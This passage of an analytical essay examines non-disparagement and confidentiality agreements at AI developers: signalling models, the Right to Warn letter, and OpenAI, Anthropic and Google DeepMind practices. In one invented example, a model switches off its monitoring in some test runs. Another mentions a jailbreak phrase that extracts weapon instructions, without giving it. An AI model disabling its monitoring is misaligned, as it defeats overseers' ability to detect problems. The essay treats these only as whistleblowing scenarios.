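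The comparison with AI safety is loose. Any employee can recognise harassment or unpaid wages, and the victims have a personal reason to warn others. Far fewer people at a developer may know that it ended a safety test early, and the people who could be harmed are mostly outsiders. A careless developer may therefore face less criticism over safety than a bad employer faces over working conditions.

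Even if releasing staff would hurt a careless developer more than a careful one, the careful one may benefit too little from the added trust to justify it. Many customers choose a model on price and ability, and regulators rarely relax a rule because a company has lenient exit agreements. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, argue that a single employer gains little by giving up agreements that stop staff from discussing workplace problems, because it bears all the harm from the criticism while job seekers doubt that it will keep its word once it has something to hide. A careful developer might reasonably keep its non-disparagement clauses for these reasons, so outsiders should not treat every developer that keeps them as careless.

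A release may also benefit a developer in ways unrelated to safety. Recruits like fair contracts, so a developer competing for researchers could release its former staff for that reason alone. Yoder describes this kind of ambiguity between states, where the receiver of a friendly act often cannot tell which issue motivated it. A release is better evidence of how a developer wants to treat its employees than of how it tests its models.

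The most serious of these difficulties is that a careless developer may have loyal staff. If it can count on them not to criticize it, it can release them from their agreements and send the same signal as a careful developer, which can mislead outsiders. It also has some control over their loyalty, since it decides whom to hire and how much equity they hold. Angry former staff can deter a careful developer from releasing them, but this only deprives outsiders of a signal.

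### Voluntary and forced releases

Given these objections, a release is at best partial evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a release should change an outsider's mind. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% belief that a developer is careful, and thinks that 90% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones would release their staff without outside pressure. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, 90 and 40 would do so. Of the 130 that release their staff, 90 are careful, or 69%:

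*P(careful | release) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69*

Now suppose the release comes in the middle of a scandal about the clauses, when 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would make it. Of 185 releases, 95 come from careful developers, so the outsider's belief that the developer is careful rises only to 51%. The same release is weaker evidence than in the earlier case because more careless developers would make it.

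A scandal has this effect because it makes the clauses expensive to keep. If refusing to release employees would cost the careless developer in the earlier example $90 million in continuing bad press, and releasing them would cost it $80 million in criticism, it saves money by releasing them even if nobody trusts it more afterwards. Yoder finds the same problem with states, whose good behaviour under pressure is a poor guide to what they will do once the pressure has gone. When China cooperated with US-led institutions in the early 2000s, American observers learned little about its long-term aims, because even a hostile China would have cooperated while it was weaker and its economy depended on access to the world market.

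Outsiders can learn more from a refusal during a scandal than from a release. On the same figures, 5 careful and 10 careless developers would refuse, so a refusal lowers the belief that a developer is careful from 50% to 33%. Without a scandal, 10 careful and 60 careless developers would keep their clauses, and the belief falls to 14%. This larger fall depends on nearly every careful developer releasing its staff unprompted. If most careful developers had never thought about their exit agreements, keeping the clauses would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

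Real cases fall between fully forced and fully voluntary. A developer might act after a private complaint that could have become public, or in response to a scandal at a competitor. A forced concession can also have a voluntary part. If the press objects only to a threat against vested equity, and the developer withdraws the threat and also ends every non-disparagement clause, pressure explains the withdrawal better than it explains ending the clauses.

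### What outsiders can learn from silence

A release also changes how outsiders should interpret what former staff do next. Suppose that 80% of careful developers, but only 30% of careless ones, would go a year without public criticism from staff who are free to speak. A year without criticism would then raise an outsider's confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 73%. If non-disparagement clauses bind the staff, 98% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones would go a year without criticism, and the outsider's confidence would rise only to 51%.

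| What outsiders see | How often, if the developer is careful | How often, if it is careless | Belief that it is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release without outside pressure | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| A release during a scandal | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A year without criticism from free staff | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| A year without criticism from gagged staff | 98% | 95% | 51% |

The table separates two reasons to care about a release. It can be a signal in itself, which depends on why the developer made it. It can also make later speech and silence informative, which depends on what former staff may now say. A forced release is nearly worthless as a signal, but former staff are just as free after it as after a voluntary one. If a developer releases its staff during a scandal and then has a quiet year, the outsider's belief goes from 50% to 51% and then to 74%. After a voluntary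 release and a quiet year it reaches 86%. (Both results assume that, among developers of the same type, the reason for the release does not affect how much criticism follows.)

Staff released from the agreements may also criticize the company publicly. On the same figures, such criticism would lower the outsider's belief from 50% to 22%. A year without criticism is reassuring only because staff could have spoken up during it.

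US state laws make it possible to observe the second effect on its own. When a law limits these agreements for every employer, no employer sends a signal by complying, but outsiders may still learn more from what staff say. Sockin and colleagues found that the gap in ratings between employers widened under such laws, so job seekers could more easily tell good employers from bad ones. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details of their identity, and job seekers find reviews that include those details more credible.

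deHaan and colleagues looked for effects on hiring in 13 states that passed such laws between 2018 and 2020. They used about 50 million job advertisements and compared offices of the same company in states with and without a law. After the laws took effect, companies filled vacancies about 2% faster, and measures of working conditions improved. The effect on hiring is small, and it did not appear in highly skilled jobs. The study suggests that skilled applicants have other ways to learn about an employer. AI researchers probably do too, through friends at the company, but most legislators and members of the public don't.

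Outsiders also need to know whether former staff are free to criticize the developer. Suppose they think the staff are equally likely to be free or gagged, regardless of the developer's type. A quiet year then raises their belief to 59%, instead of the 73% it would reach if they knew the staff were free. This concern motivated *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. A clause that keeps the agreement secret can therefore make silence less informative even when the staff are free.

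### Sunk costs, tied hands and promises that last

The 73% figure is based on the assumption that former staff are free for the whole year and trust that they will stay free. Those who expect the developer to reverse the release may keep quiet. How long the freedom lasts also affects how much a release harms the developer, because most of the harm comes later.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends resources at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. An honest sender loses little by tying its hands, since it expects to keep its word.

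A release is closer to tying hands than to a sunk cost, because sending a letter to former employees costs almost nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these categories to AI and gives a public commitment to test models as an example of tying hands. A developer that breaks such a commitment suffers only if someone finds out. Former staff who can speak freely make discovery more likely, so a release can also make the developer's other promises more credible.

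The match isn't perfect, because even a developer that keeps every promise will face some unfair criticism. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) uses "installment costs" to mean costs that a sender commits to paying in the future, whatever happens. Quek adds that the sender may be tempted to stop paying, and may then need to tie its hands to be believed. A developer that can bring the clauses back is in this position. Suppose the careless developer in the example could silence people again after the second damaging criticism. The release would then cost it $20 million rather than $80 million, so it could afford to imitate the careful one.

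The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier explained why giving up options can be useful. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), he described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He also noted that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would rely on their promises if they couldn't be. By that reasoning, a signed release is worth more to Joan, the model tester in the earlier example, than a statement of Calder's intentions, because she could rely on the release in court.

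Schelling also saw that the parties to a contract can often undo it. In his example, the buyer of a house bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. The bet should convince the seller that the buyer won't go higher, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A release has the same weakness, because Calder makes the promise to Joan, and Joan can later sell back her freedom to speak, perhaps as part of a settlement. Schelling's remedy was to bet with many people, so that buying them all out becomes too expensive. A developer that releases several hundred people would find it similarly hard to buy back everyone's silence, although it might need to buy back only the silence of the few who know the most.

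He also warned that visible loopholes make a commitment less credible. A promise not to enforce a clause has an obvious loophole, because the clause is still in the contract. Yoder, citing Fearon, adds that a weak signal is a bad sign when an honest sender could send a strong one without losing anything. A developer that never intends to enforce a clause loses little by ending it, so outsiders may reasonably ask why it offered only a promise. The reason may just be a cautious lawyer, so offering only a promise is mild evidence against the developer.

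### Three tests: cost, revocability and scope

The credibility of an actual release depends first on how much the developer stands to lose by it, and whether a careless developer would lose more. A small loss may not persuade anyone. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs all made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but not when they were low. The loss also has to be weighed against the pressure on the developer at the time, since a scandal can make refusing more damaging than even a release that exposes the developer to serious harm.

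The second test is whether the developer can reverse the concession. That depends on whether it ended the clauses in writing or only promised not to enforce them, and whether it can still put new ones in the contracts of people who leave later. If people who leave next year sign the old terms, their silence will be uninformative even though past staff were released.

The third test is the scope of the release, meaning how many people it covers, whether they include those who know the most, and what they can now say. Suppose a release ends the non-disparagement clauses but confidentiality agreements still keep many critics quiet, so that 60% of careless developers have a quiet year instead of 30%. A quiet year would then raise an outsider's belief from 50% to only 57%.

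## The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

Ending a non-disparagement clause leaves the confidentiality agreement in force. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo, thirteen current and former AI staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking developers to loosen both kinds of restriction. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he wanted to show the request was not aimed only at OpenAI. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

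### Risks that break no law

The signatories argued that developers know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. Staff could inform both, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company. The signatories wrote that whistleblower law was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

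Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Hilton thought the policy thorough, but if managers gave the testing team too little time to follow it, OpenAI could break a public promise without breaking any law. An employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except OpenAI. A law could protect that employee, but *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI, warns that a company can get around such a law with a broad confidentiality agreement unless the law makes the agreement unenforceable.

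Some readers thought the letter lacked substance. It described no particular incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said that some staff thought Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but also complained that such letters rarely describe what safe development would look like.

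Microsoft later withdrew its denial. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote in an August letter to Sam Altman that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it, and that Microsoft changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press followed up. Until Microsoft changed its account, outsiders had one person's word against a large company's.

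### What each principle covers

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, explained his understanding of it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. He also distinguished trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from confidential information, which is anything non-public. Confidential information includes trade secrets, internal discussions, and safety work that gives no competitive advantage.

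| Principle | What the company would promise | What staff could draw on, as Saunders reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Not to make or enforce an agreement against risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit" | Public facts and personal opinions |
| Anonymous reporting | To provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | Confidential information about a concern |
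| Open criticism | To support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise risk-related concerns with the same bodies or the public, if trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected | Confidential information about a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| Last-resort disclosure | Not to retaliate against staff who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed" | All confidential information about a concern |

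### No agreements against criticism

A company that accepted the non-disparagement principle could not sue a critic for breaking a non-disparagement agreement or punish her through equity she has already earned. This goes further than OpenAI's promise in May not to cancel vested units, because excluding a critic from tender offers would also hinder a vested benefit. Saunders listed whether OpenAI would exclude critics this way as a question the company had still not answered. Unlike a release, which covers only people who have already signed, the principle also covers future agreements.

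The principle would leave the company's confidentiality agreements as they are. It also would not stop the company from dismissing a current employee for criticising it, since the only retaliation the principle forbids is through vested benefits.

If the company published its standard exit agreement, outsiders could read it to check most of this. A critic whom the company excludes from a share sale will know and can say so. Secret settlements would be harder to check.

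Mutual non-disparagement clauses, which OpenAI left in place in May, are an awkward case. The signatories made no exception for them, but a former executive may want the company to remain bound by its promise not to criticise him. The two sides could exempt statements about risk and still ban personal attacks, but some statements are both, such as a claim that the chief executive misled the board about a safety test. In his commentary, Saunders gives the principle without the words "risk-related". That version would rule out non-disparagement clauses altogether, so nobody would have to separate the two kinds of criticism.

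### An anonymous route past management

Companies normally decide who hears about a problem first, which gives managers a chance to play it down. The anonymous reporting principle would take away that control and prevent companies from knowing who had complained. Saunders wanted each report to reach the board and the outside bodies at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest could assess it. The independent organisation would have to protect the confidential details, but it could announce that it had received several concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

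Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests why anonymity might matter even for reports to a company's own board. As Mowshowitz summarised it, Aschenbrenner shared a memo about weak security with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information. He says the company told him that the memo was why it had fired him rather than warned him.

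An outsider can find out who receives the reports and whether the independent organisation depends on the company for money, but it is harder to see whether anyone acts on the reports. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports its hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who made one. The answers would help, but a hotline might receive no reports either because the company is well run or because staff don't trust the hotline.

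Software also can't fully protect anonymity when only a few people know the facts being reported. Suppose Joan, the model tester at Calder, wants to report that a model switched off its monitoring in 4 of 50 runs, and only she and two colleagues ran the test. Anyone at Calder who reads the report will know it came from one of those three people. She could leave out the figures, but then her concern would be less convincing.

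### Open criticism that protects trade secrets

As Saunders reads it, the open criticism principle would loosen the confidentiality agreement itself. He imagined a company whose staff openly say among themselves that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Repeating this in public would not help a competitor build anything, but a broad confidentiality agreement forbids it. Under the principle, the company could no longer keep such embarrassing facts private. The letter's wording is less clear, because this principle does not mention confidential information. A company could claim to follow it while letting staff discuss only what is already public.

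Outsiders could read a confidentiality agreement to see whether the company had narrowed it, but the company's culture would be harder to observe. In another of Saunders's examples, a company invites staff to post each month about their safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. The public sees only cheerful posts, which it might also see if the work were going well. Better evidence would be employees who criticised the company under their own names and still had their jobs and responsibilities a year later.

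The protection for trade secrets does not cover everything that is dangerous to publish. If Joan found a phrase that reliably got Calder's model to explain how to make a weapon, the phrase would not be a trade secret by Saunders's definition, because it would not help anyone copy the model. But publishing it before Calder fixed the problem would help attackers. However, the signatories accepted, under the last-resort principle, that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Joan could probably warn the public that the safeguards fail without giving the phrase.

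### Public disclosure as a last resort

The last-resort principle would take the most control away from a company. If other ways of raising a concern had failed, the company could not dismiss or sue an employee for publishing its confidential information about the risk, possibly including trade secrets. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous reporting process, if one existed that met the letter's conditions. Until such a process existed, employees would "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company that adopted the principle without building one would therefore permit public disclosure straight away.

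Saunders saw the principle as a way to make the other channels work. Companies have an incentive to design procedures that keep everything quiet, and the possibility of public disclosure would give them a reason to respond. He wrote that if the procedures were fair and responsive, nobody should ever need to go public.

Outsiders would learn whether a company meant its promise not to retaliate only after someone had relied on it. Even then, the company could say that it had dismissed the person for another reason, or that the information had nothing to do with risk. Mowshowitz doubted that any such promise was credible. This weakens the principle as a signal, because a careless developer, which has the most to lose by keeping the promise, can still make it and then break it when a damaging disclosure comes. Dropping a non-disparagement clause is much easier to verify, but a careless developer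 has less to lose by doing that than by keeping a promise not to retaliate.

The signatories also did not specify who decides that a process has failed. In Saunders's example, an employee named Eve reports a concern, waits the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply, hears nothing, and then tells a reporter as little confidential information as she can. But suppose the company replies on day 29 that it has considered her concern, disagrees, and will launch the product. If Eve can decide that this counts as failure, the company risks a leak after every serious disagreement, but if the company decides, the promise is worth very little. The independent organisation that receives anonymous reports could settle the question if both sides trusted it.

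### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake, though he agreed that whistleblower protections should exist in some form. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, he wrote that disclosing a developer's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", and that the signatories were in effect asking for "carte blanche" for safety staff to disclose whatever they judged right. He would have preferred that they ask only for the right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. The non-disparagement principle covers roughly that, so his objection barely applies to it.

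"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted, since they limited disclosure to risk-related information and accepted that an adequate internal process should come first. The phrase fits better when a company has no such process, because employees would then have to rely mostly on their own judgement. Mowshowitz also rejected the phrase but thought the last-resort principle went too far. He would keep the rule against leaks and expect employees to break it only in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask that they not be sued or blacklisted.

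LawAI has suggested a government hotline or office for AI disclosures. It could handle sensitive material securely and make trade secrets less likely to reach competitors, which would address much of the worry about leaks. However, a developer cannot set up such an office on its own, and an employee would still need another option if the office ignored her.

Critics could also object that "risk-related" is vague. Saunders's definition covers almost any complaint about a product, from biased answers to human extinction. Some of this breadth was deliberate, because Hilton hoped for support from people who worry about fairness as well as those who worry about catastrophes. Saunders replied that these were principles rather than laws, and that any company adopting them would need to work out the details. He did set some limits, for instance by counting it as misuse if an employee used an open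 forum to attack her manager over something unrelated to the systems she was developing. The vagueness matters little for the non-disparagement principle, since a company can avoid the problem by dropping the whole clause. It matters more for the last-resort principle, under which someone's job could depend on what "risk-related" means.

Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He wrote that their leaders had long let staff talk publicly about the dangers of AI, on the one condition that they did not share confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to publicise what they heard, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this need not happen. Her colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted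 her to be reasonable.

Askell's experience answers only part of the objection, because stopping a launch internally is different from publishing confidential details afterwards. Saunders replies that staff would rarely publish anything if the internal channels worked. That is plausible in the long run, but product teams might become guarded as soon as a company announced the policy, before anyone knew whether the channels worked.

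### How OpenAI's answer compares

OpenAI replied on the day of the letter. In a statement quoted by Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. It also warned that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and harm the US lead in AI.

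OpenAI came closest to accepting the non-disparagement principle. Android Authority reported that OpenAI said it had released all former employees and removed the clauses from its standard exit papers, with no mention of the exception for mutual clauses. According to Warren and Trahan, OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees. If that is accurate, the exception no longer applied by then. Warren and Trahan asked to see the messages OpenAI had sent, but the company had not published them.

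OpenAI was less clear about vested benefits. The senators had asked it to give up any power to penalise critics by barring them from tender offers, and it answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Hilton wrote that the agreements people signed on joining OpenAI had allowed it to take vested equity from anyone it dismissed for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. He credited the company with removing the term but noted that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages".

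The hotline, called the Integrity Line, predates the letter. OpenAI told the senators it had introduced the line in March 2024, and later gave the date as April. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading developer to publish its internal policy on raising concerns, and in January 2026 it replaced that policy with a much longer version (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Policy of October 2024 | Policy of January 2026 |
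|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns it names | Violations of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| What happens to an objection to a launch | It goes to the team responsible for the decision | The compliance team reviews it with experts and may send it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee |
| Reply to the person who reports | Feedback "as appropriate" | Deadlines for reports of misconduct; for safety concerns, a notice when the review ends |
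| Outside bodies it names | Government agencies | Government agencies and legislators such as Congress |

The revision matters most for the kind of problem Hilton described. Under the 2024 policy, if an employee thought a launch was rushed but could not identify a broken rule, her complaint would have gone back to the people in charge of the launch. The 2026 policy covers her concern and gives it another route. But OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation, and the compliance team can close it by finding that the right people were involved in the decision.

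AIWI, the whistleblower support group, had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy, though OpenAI said it was already revising it. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive policy any leading developer had published. AIWI also found no right of appeal, no clear evidence that the compliance team was independent of executives, and no commitment to report publicly on how the system was working. The new policy also doesn't make clear that staff could enforce its ban on retaliation in court, beyond the protection they already have by statute.

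The hotline still falls well short of what the signatories requested. Reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which decides whether the board sees them. Staff can contact a regulator separately, but OpenAI names no independent expert organisation to receive their concerns. The company says it cannot use metadata to identify anonymous reporters, but it gives them no way to check this. Outside the European Union, the policy does not list former employees among the people it covers.

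OpenAI's position on open criticism sounds similar to the signatories'. When it published the 2026 policy, OpenAI said that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. But the policy lists any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, whether or not the information is a trade secret. An employee who told a reporter about a careless remark in a safety meeting could be breaking the rules. The policy also doesn't specify what staff may share with outside safety groups. Three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on this after it dismissed them in October 2026.

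OpenAI has not accepted the last-resort principle. It mentions protected disclosure to the public only in the policy's appendix for the European Union. The appendix says the law may protect someone who goes to the media if an internal report or a report to the authorities has not led to appropriate action, or if the public is in imminent danger. These conditions resemble the signatories', but OpenAI is describing a law it has to follow. The appendix also ties protection to possible breaches of EU law, so an employee who publicised a dangerous but lawful decision might not be protected.

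## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers responded

OpenAI's competitors hire from the same small pool of researchers, so the reports of May 2024 also raised questions about their contracts. Two have since acknowledged using non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic did so in the summer of 2024, after a public accusation, and Google DeepMind did so in November 2026, after a former engineer ignored her clause and spoke to the press. Nobody has reported that either company threatened vested equity, which was the harshest feature of OpenAI's agreements. But unlike OpenAI, neither has announced a general release of its former staff.

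### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, presents safety as its reason for existing. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers, wrote that he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. According to Habryka, the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. He based this on private information he could not share. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

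Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had come to recognise that this conflicted with its mission, he wrote, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against signers who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

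The non-disparagement clauses in these severance agreements put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's had, because an employee who turns down severance gives up only money she has not yet earned. McCandlish described the clauses as standard corporate boilerplate, which is plausible for severance agreements.

Anthropic did not say how many people signed, and the number is unclear. Some readers took McCandlish to mean that Anthropic had asked everyone who left to sign. Others pointed out that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in mid-2023 said he was not offered any. Another, who left in mid-2022, had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement and did not think Habryka's post was about him. If he was right, at least two people had received such an agreement. A current employee reread his own contract and found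 no such clause, but this was weak evidence because employees might see the agreement only when they leave, as happened at OpenAI.

### The dispute over McCandlish's reply

In the reply, McCandlish apologized that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade the signer to mention the non-disparagement clause at all. He asked whether McCandlish's statement was a lie, and wanted Anthropic to confirm on the record that it had asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements.

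The employee who left in 2022 supported Habryka on the facts. His agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or its terms, and he saw no way to misread it. But he thought McCandlish might not have known that the agreement existed, and wrote that he did not think Anthropic had acted that badly.

Anthropic replied that it was not denying that it had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. It meant that anyone who had signed one could now say so, regardless of any earlier secrecy clause. Habryka noted that Anthropic had still avoided plainly confirming that it had offered such agreements.

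According to the signer, "unclear" was wrong about at least one agreement, and the error made the company look better. An honest mistake is quite possible, since a founder may know the standard template but not what the company sent to a particular person two years earlier. Outsiders could compare the two accounts only because Anthropic had by then released the signer, so he was free to describe what he had signed.

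### What Anthropic's promise left open

The same former employee asked whether Anthropic would still enforce its old clauses against criticism that had nothing to do with safety. He argued that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees to sign such clauses, it should want to release past employees too. Anthropic responded by releasing him from his whole clause. He took this as a good sign, but wrote that the company's position on everyone else remained unclear.

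Suppose Joan, the invented model tester, had taken severance from Calder, and Calder had then made her the same promise. She could say publicly that Calder cut a safety test short, but she would still risk a legal claim if she said its sales staff misled customers about prices. If she said Calder privately lobbied against a safety law it publicly praised, she would have to guess whether its lawyers would count that as a safety concern.

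Anthropic invited people who had signed non-disparagement agreements to email its human resources department with questions. That helps those who have already decided to speak, but people who are undecided may prefer not to ask, because emailing would reveal that they might be about to criticise the company. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by sending every signer a letter of release.

Anthropic also wrote that it would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations, for example under mutual agreements. In such an agreement, Anthropic might have promised not to criticise a departing executive. The executive would still be allowed to raise safety concerns, because McCandlish had offered that permission to anyone who had signed. OpenAI's May memo, by contrast, left the former employee's side of mutual agreements in force.

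One critic argued that Anthropic should have disclosed its agreements when the OpenAI story broke, rather than after Habryka drew attention to them. Another writer defended the company, saying that legal changes take time and that far less money was at stake than at OpenAI. Anthropic says it started changing its templates on 1 June, but outsiders have only its word for this. If the date is right, the company began nine days after OpenAI's memo and before Habryka's public accusation. The change for future leavers would then have been partly voluntary, although the scandal at OpenAI had already shown developers the harm such clauses could do to a company. The promise to past signers looks more like a response to Habryka, because Anthropic announced it only in reply to him.

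In October 2024 Anthropic added a version of the promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests and safeguards its models. The policy ruled out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It improved on McCandlish's reply by also covering future agreements and by putting the promise in a formal policy. Like the reply, however, it was limited to safety concerns, so Anthropic could still use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects as long as signers could reveal that the clauses existed.

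### Anthropic's anonymous reporting line

In his reply, McCandlish also mentioned an internal line for anonymously reporting violations of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This would cover Jacob Hilton's example of a company that violates its own testing policy without breaking the law.

An Anthropic employee described how the company's reporting line worked in 2024. A two-page policy linked to a reporting platform run by another company. The link was public, so people could use it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. They could attach documents to a report, and they received a random password for logging in later to exchange messages.

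By default, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust him could report to the board through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When readers asked how someone should report a complaint about the chief executive, the employee said he would probably email another board member, and offered to suggest adding that option to the policy. He conceded that when only one person could have written a report, the company could do little to hide that person's identity and could only promise not to retaliate.

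Anthropic's line went only to its own leaders and board, unlike the channel that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Former employees could also use it, which was not true of OpenAI's.

### Sofia Liguori and Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route power through the electricity grid more efficiently. During her maternity leave, she grew increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

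*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts how Liguori first tried to change the company from inside. After returning to work in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues asking to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles in internal channels. She says posts containing the word "genocide" disappeared because they broke a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against a contract with the Pentagon.

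Google signed the contract in April 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

Liguori's employment contract banned her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore the ban. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she also shared the agreement itself as part of her public resignation. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

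Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, who could refuse OpenAI's exit agreement, Liguori had accepted her non-disparagement clause when she took the job. By the time she had something to criticise, she could only keep quiet or break her promise.

Much of Liguori's criticism concerned contracts that the press had already covered in detail, so the non-disparagement clause was her main legal obstacle. She was also objecting to how Google sells its technology, not to an accident or a failed test. Under a promise limited to safety concerns, like Anthropic's, she might have had to argue that military use counts as a safety concern.

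### What Google changed in November 2026

Liguori was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October over the company's military work. Their departures prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Since they had to check, some may have forgotten the clause or never noticed it. Such a clause keeps few people from speaking until someone draws attention to it, and then it may make them more careful about what they say.

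Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to the dystopia in George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after reading one employment contract and interviewing two current employees, who feared retaliation and stayed anonymous. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them making the staff's main argument, that the reason for the clause "is to basically intimidate people," even "if it's not enforceable."

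Google made two concessions. An executive told staff that the company does not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who have left. A spokesperson also told the Post that Google had recently stopped extending the ban past the end of employment in contracts for new hires. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the fullest summary of these changes. Staff wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, because the executive's assurance left them unsure what they could safely say.

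| A UK researcher who... | What her contract contains | What Google has told staff or the press |
|---|---|---|
| joins on the new terms | No ban on criticism after she leaves | It has removed that part of the clause |
| works there on the old terms and later leaves | A lifelong ban | It does not enforce the ban against former staff |
| has already left, as Liguori has | A lifelong ban | It does not enforce the ban against former staff |

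The new contracts drop only the restriction that applies after employment, and the assurance covers only people who have left, so neither clearly protects someone who criticises Google while still working there.

Google changed its contracts only for future hires. Former staff are still under the same clause, though they now have an assurance they can cite. If Google never enforced the clause against them, as its statement implies, its practice towards them has not changed either. The summary of Breese's article therefore overstates the change when it credits Liguori with helping to force a "U-turn on gagging former staff". It is also uncertain whether the new contracts were a response to Liguori, because Google said only that the change was recent.

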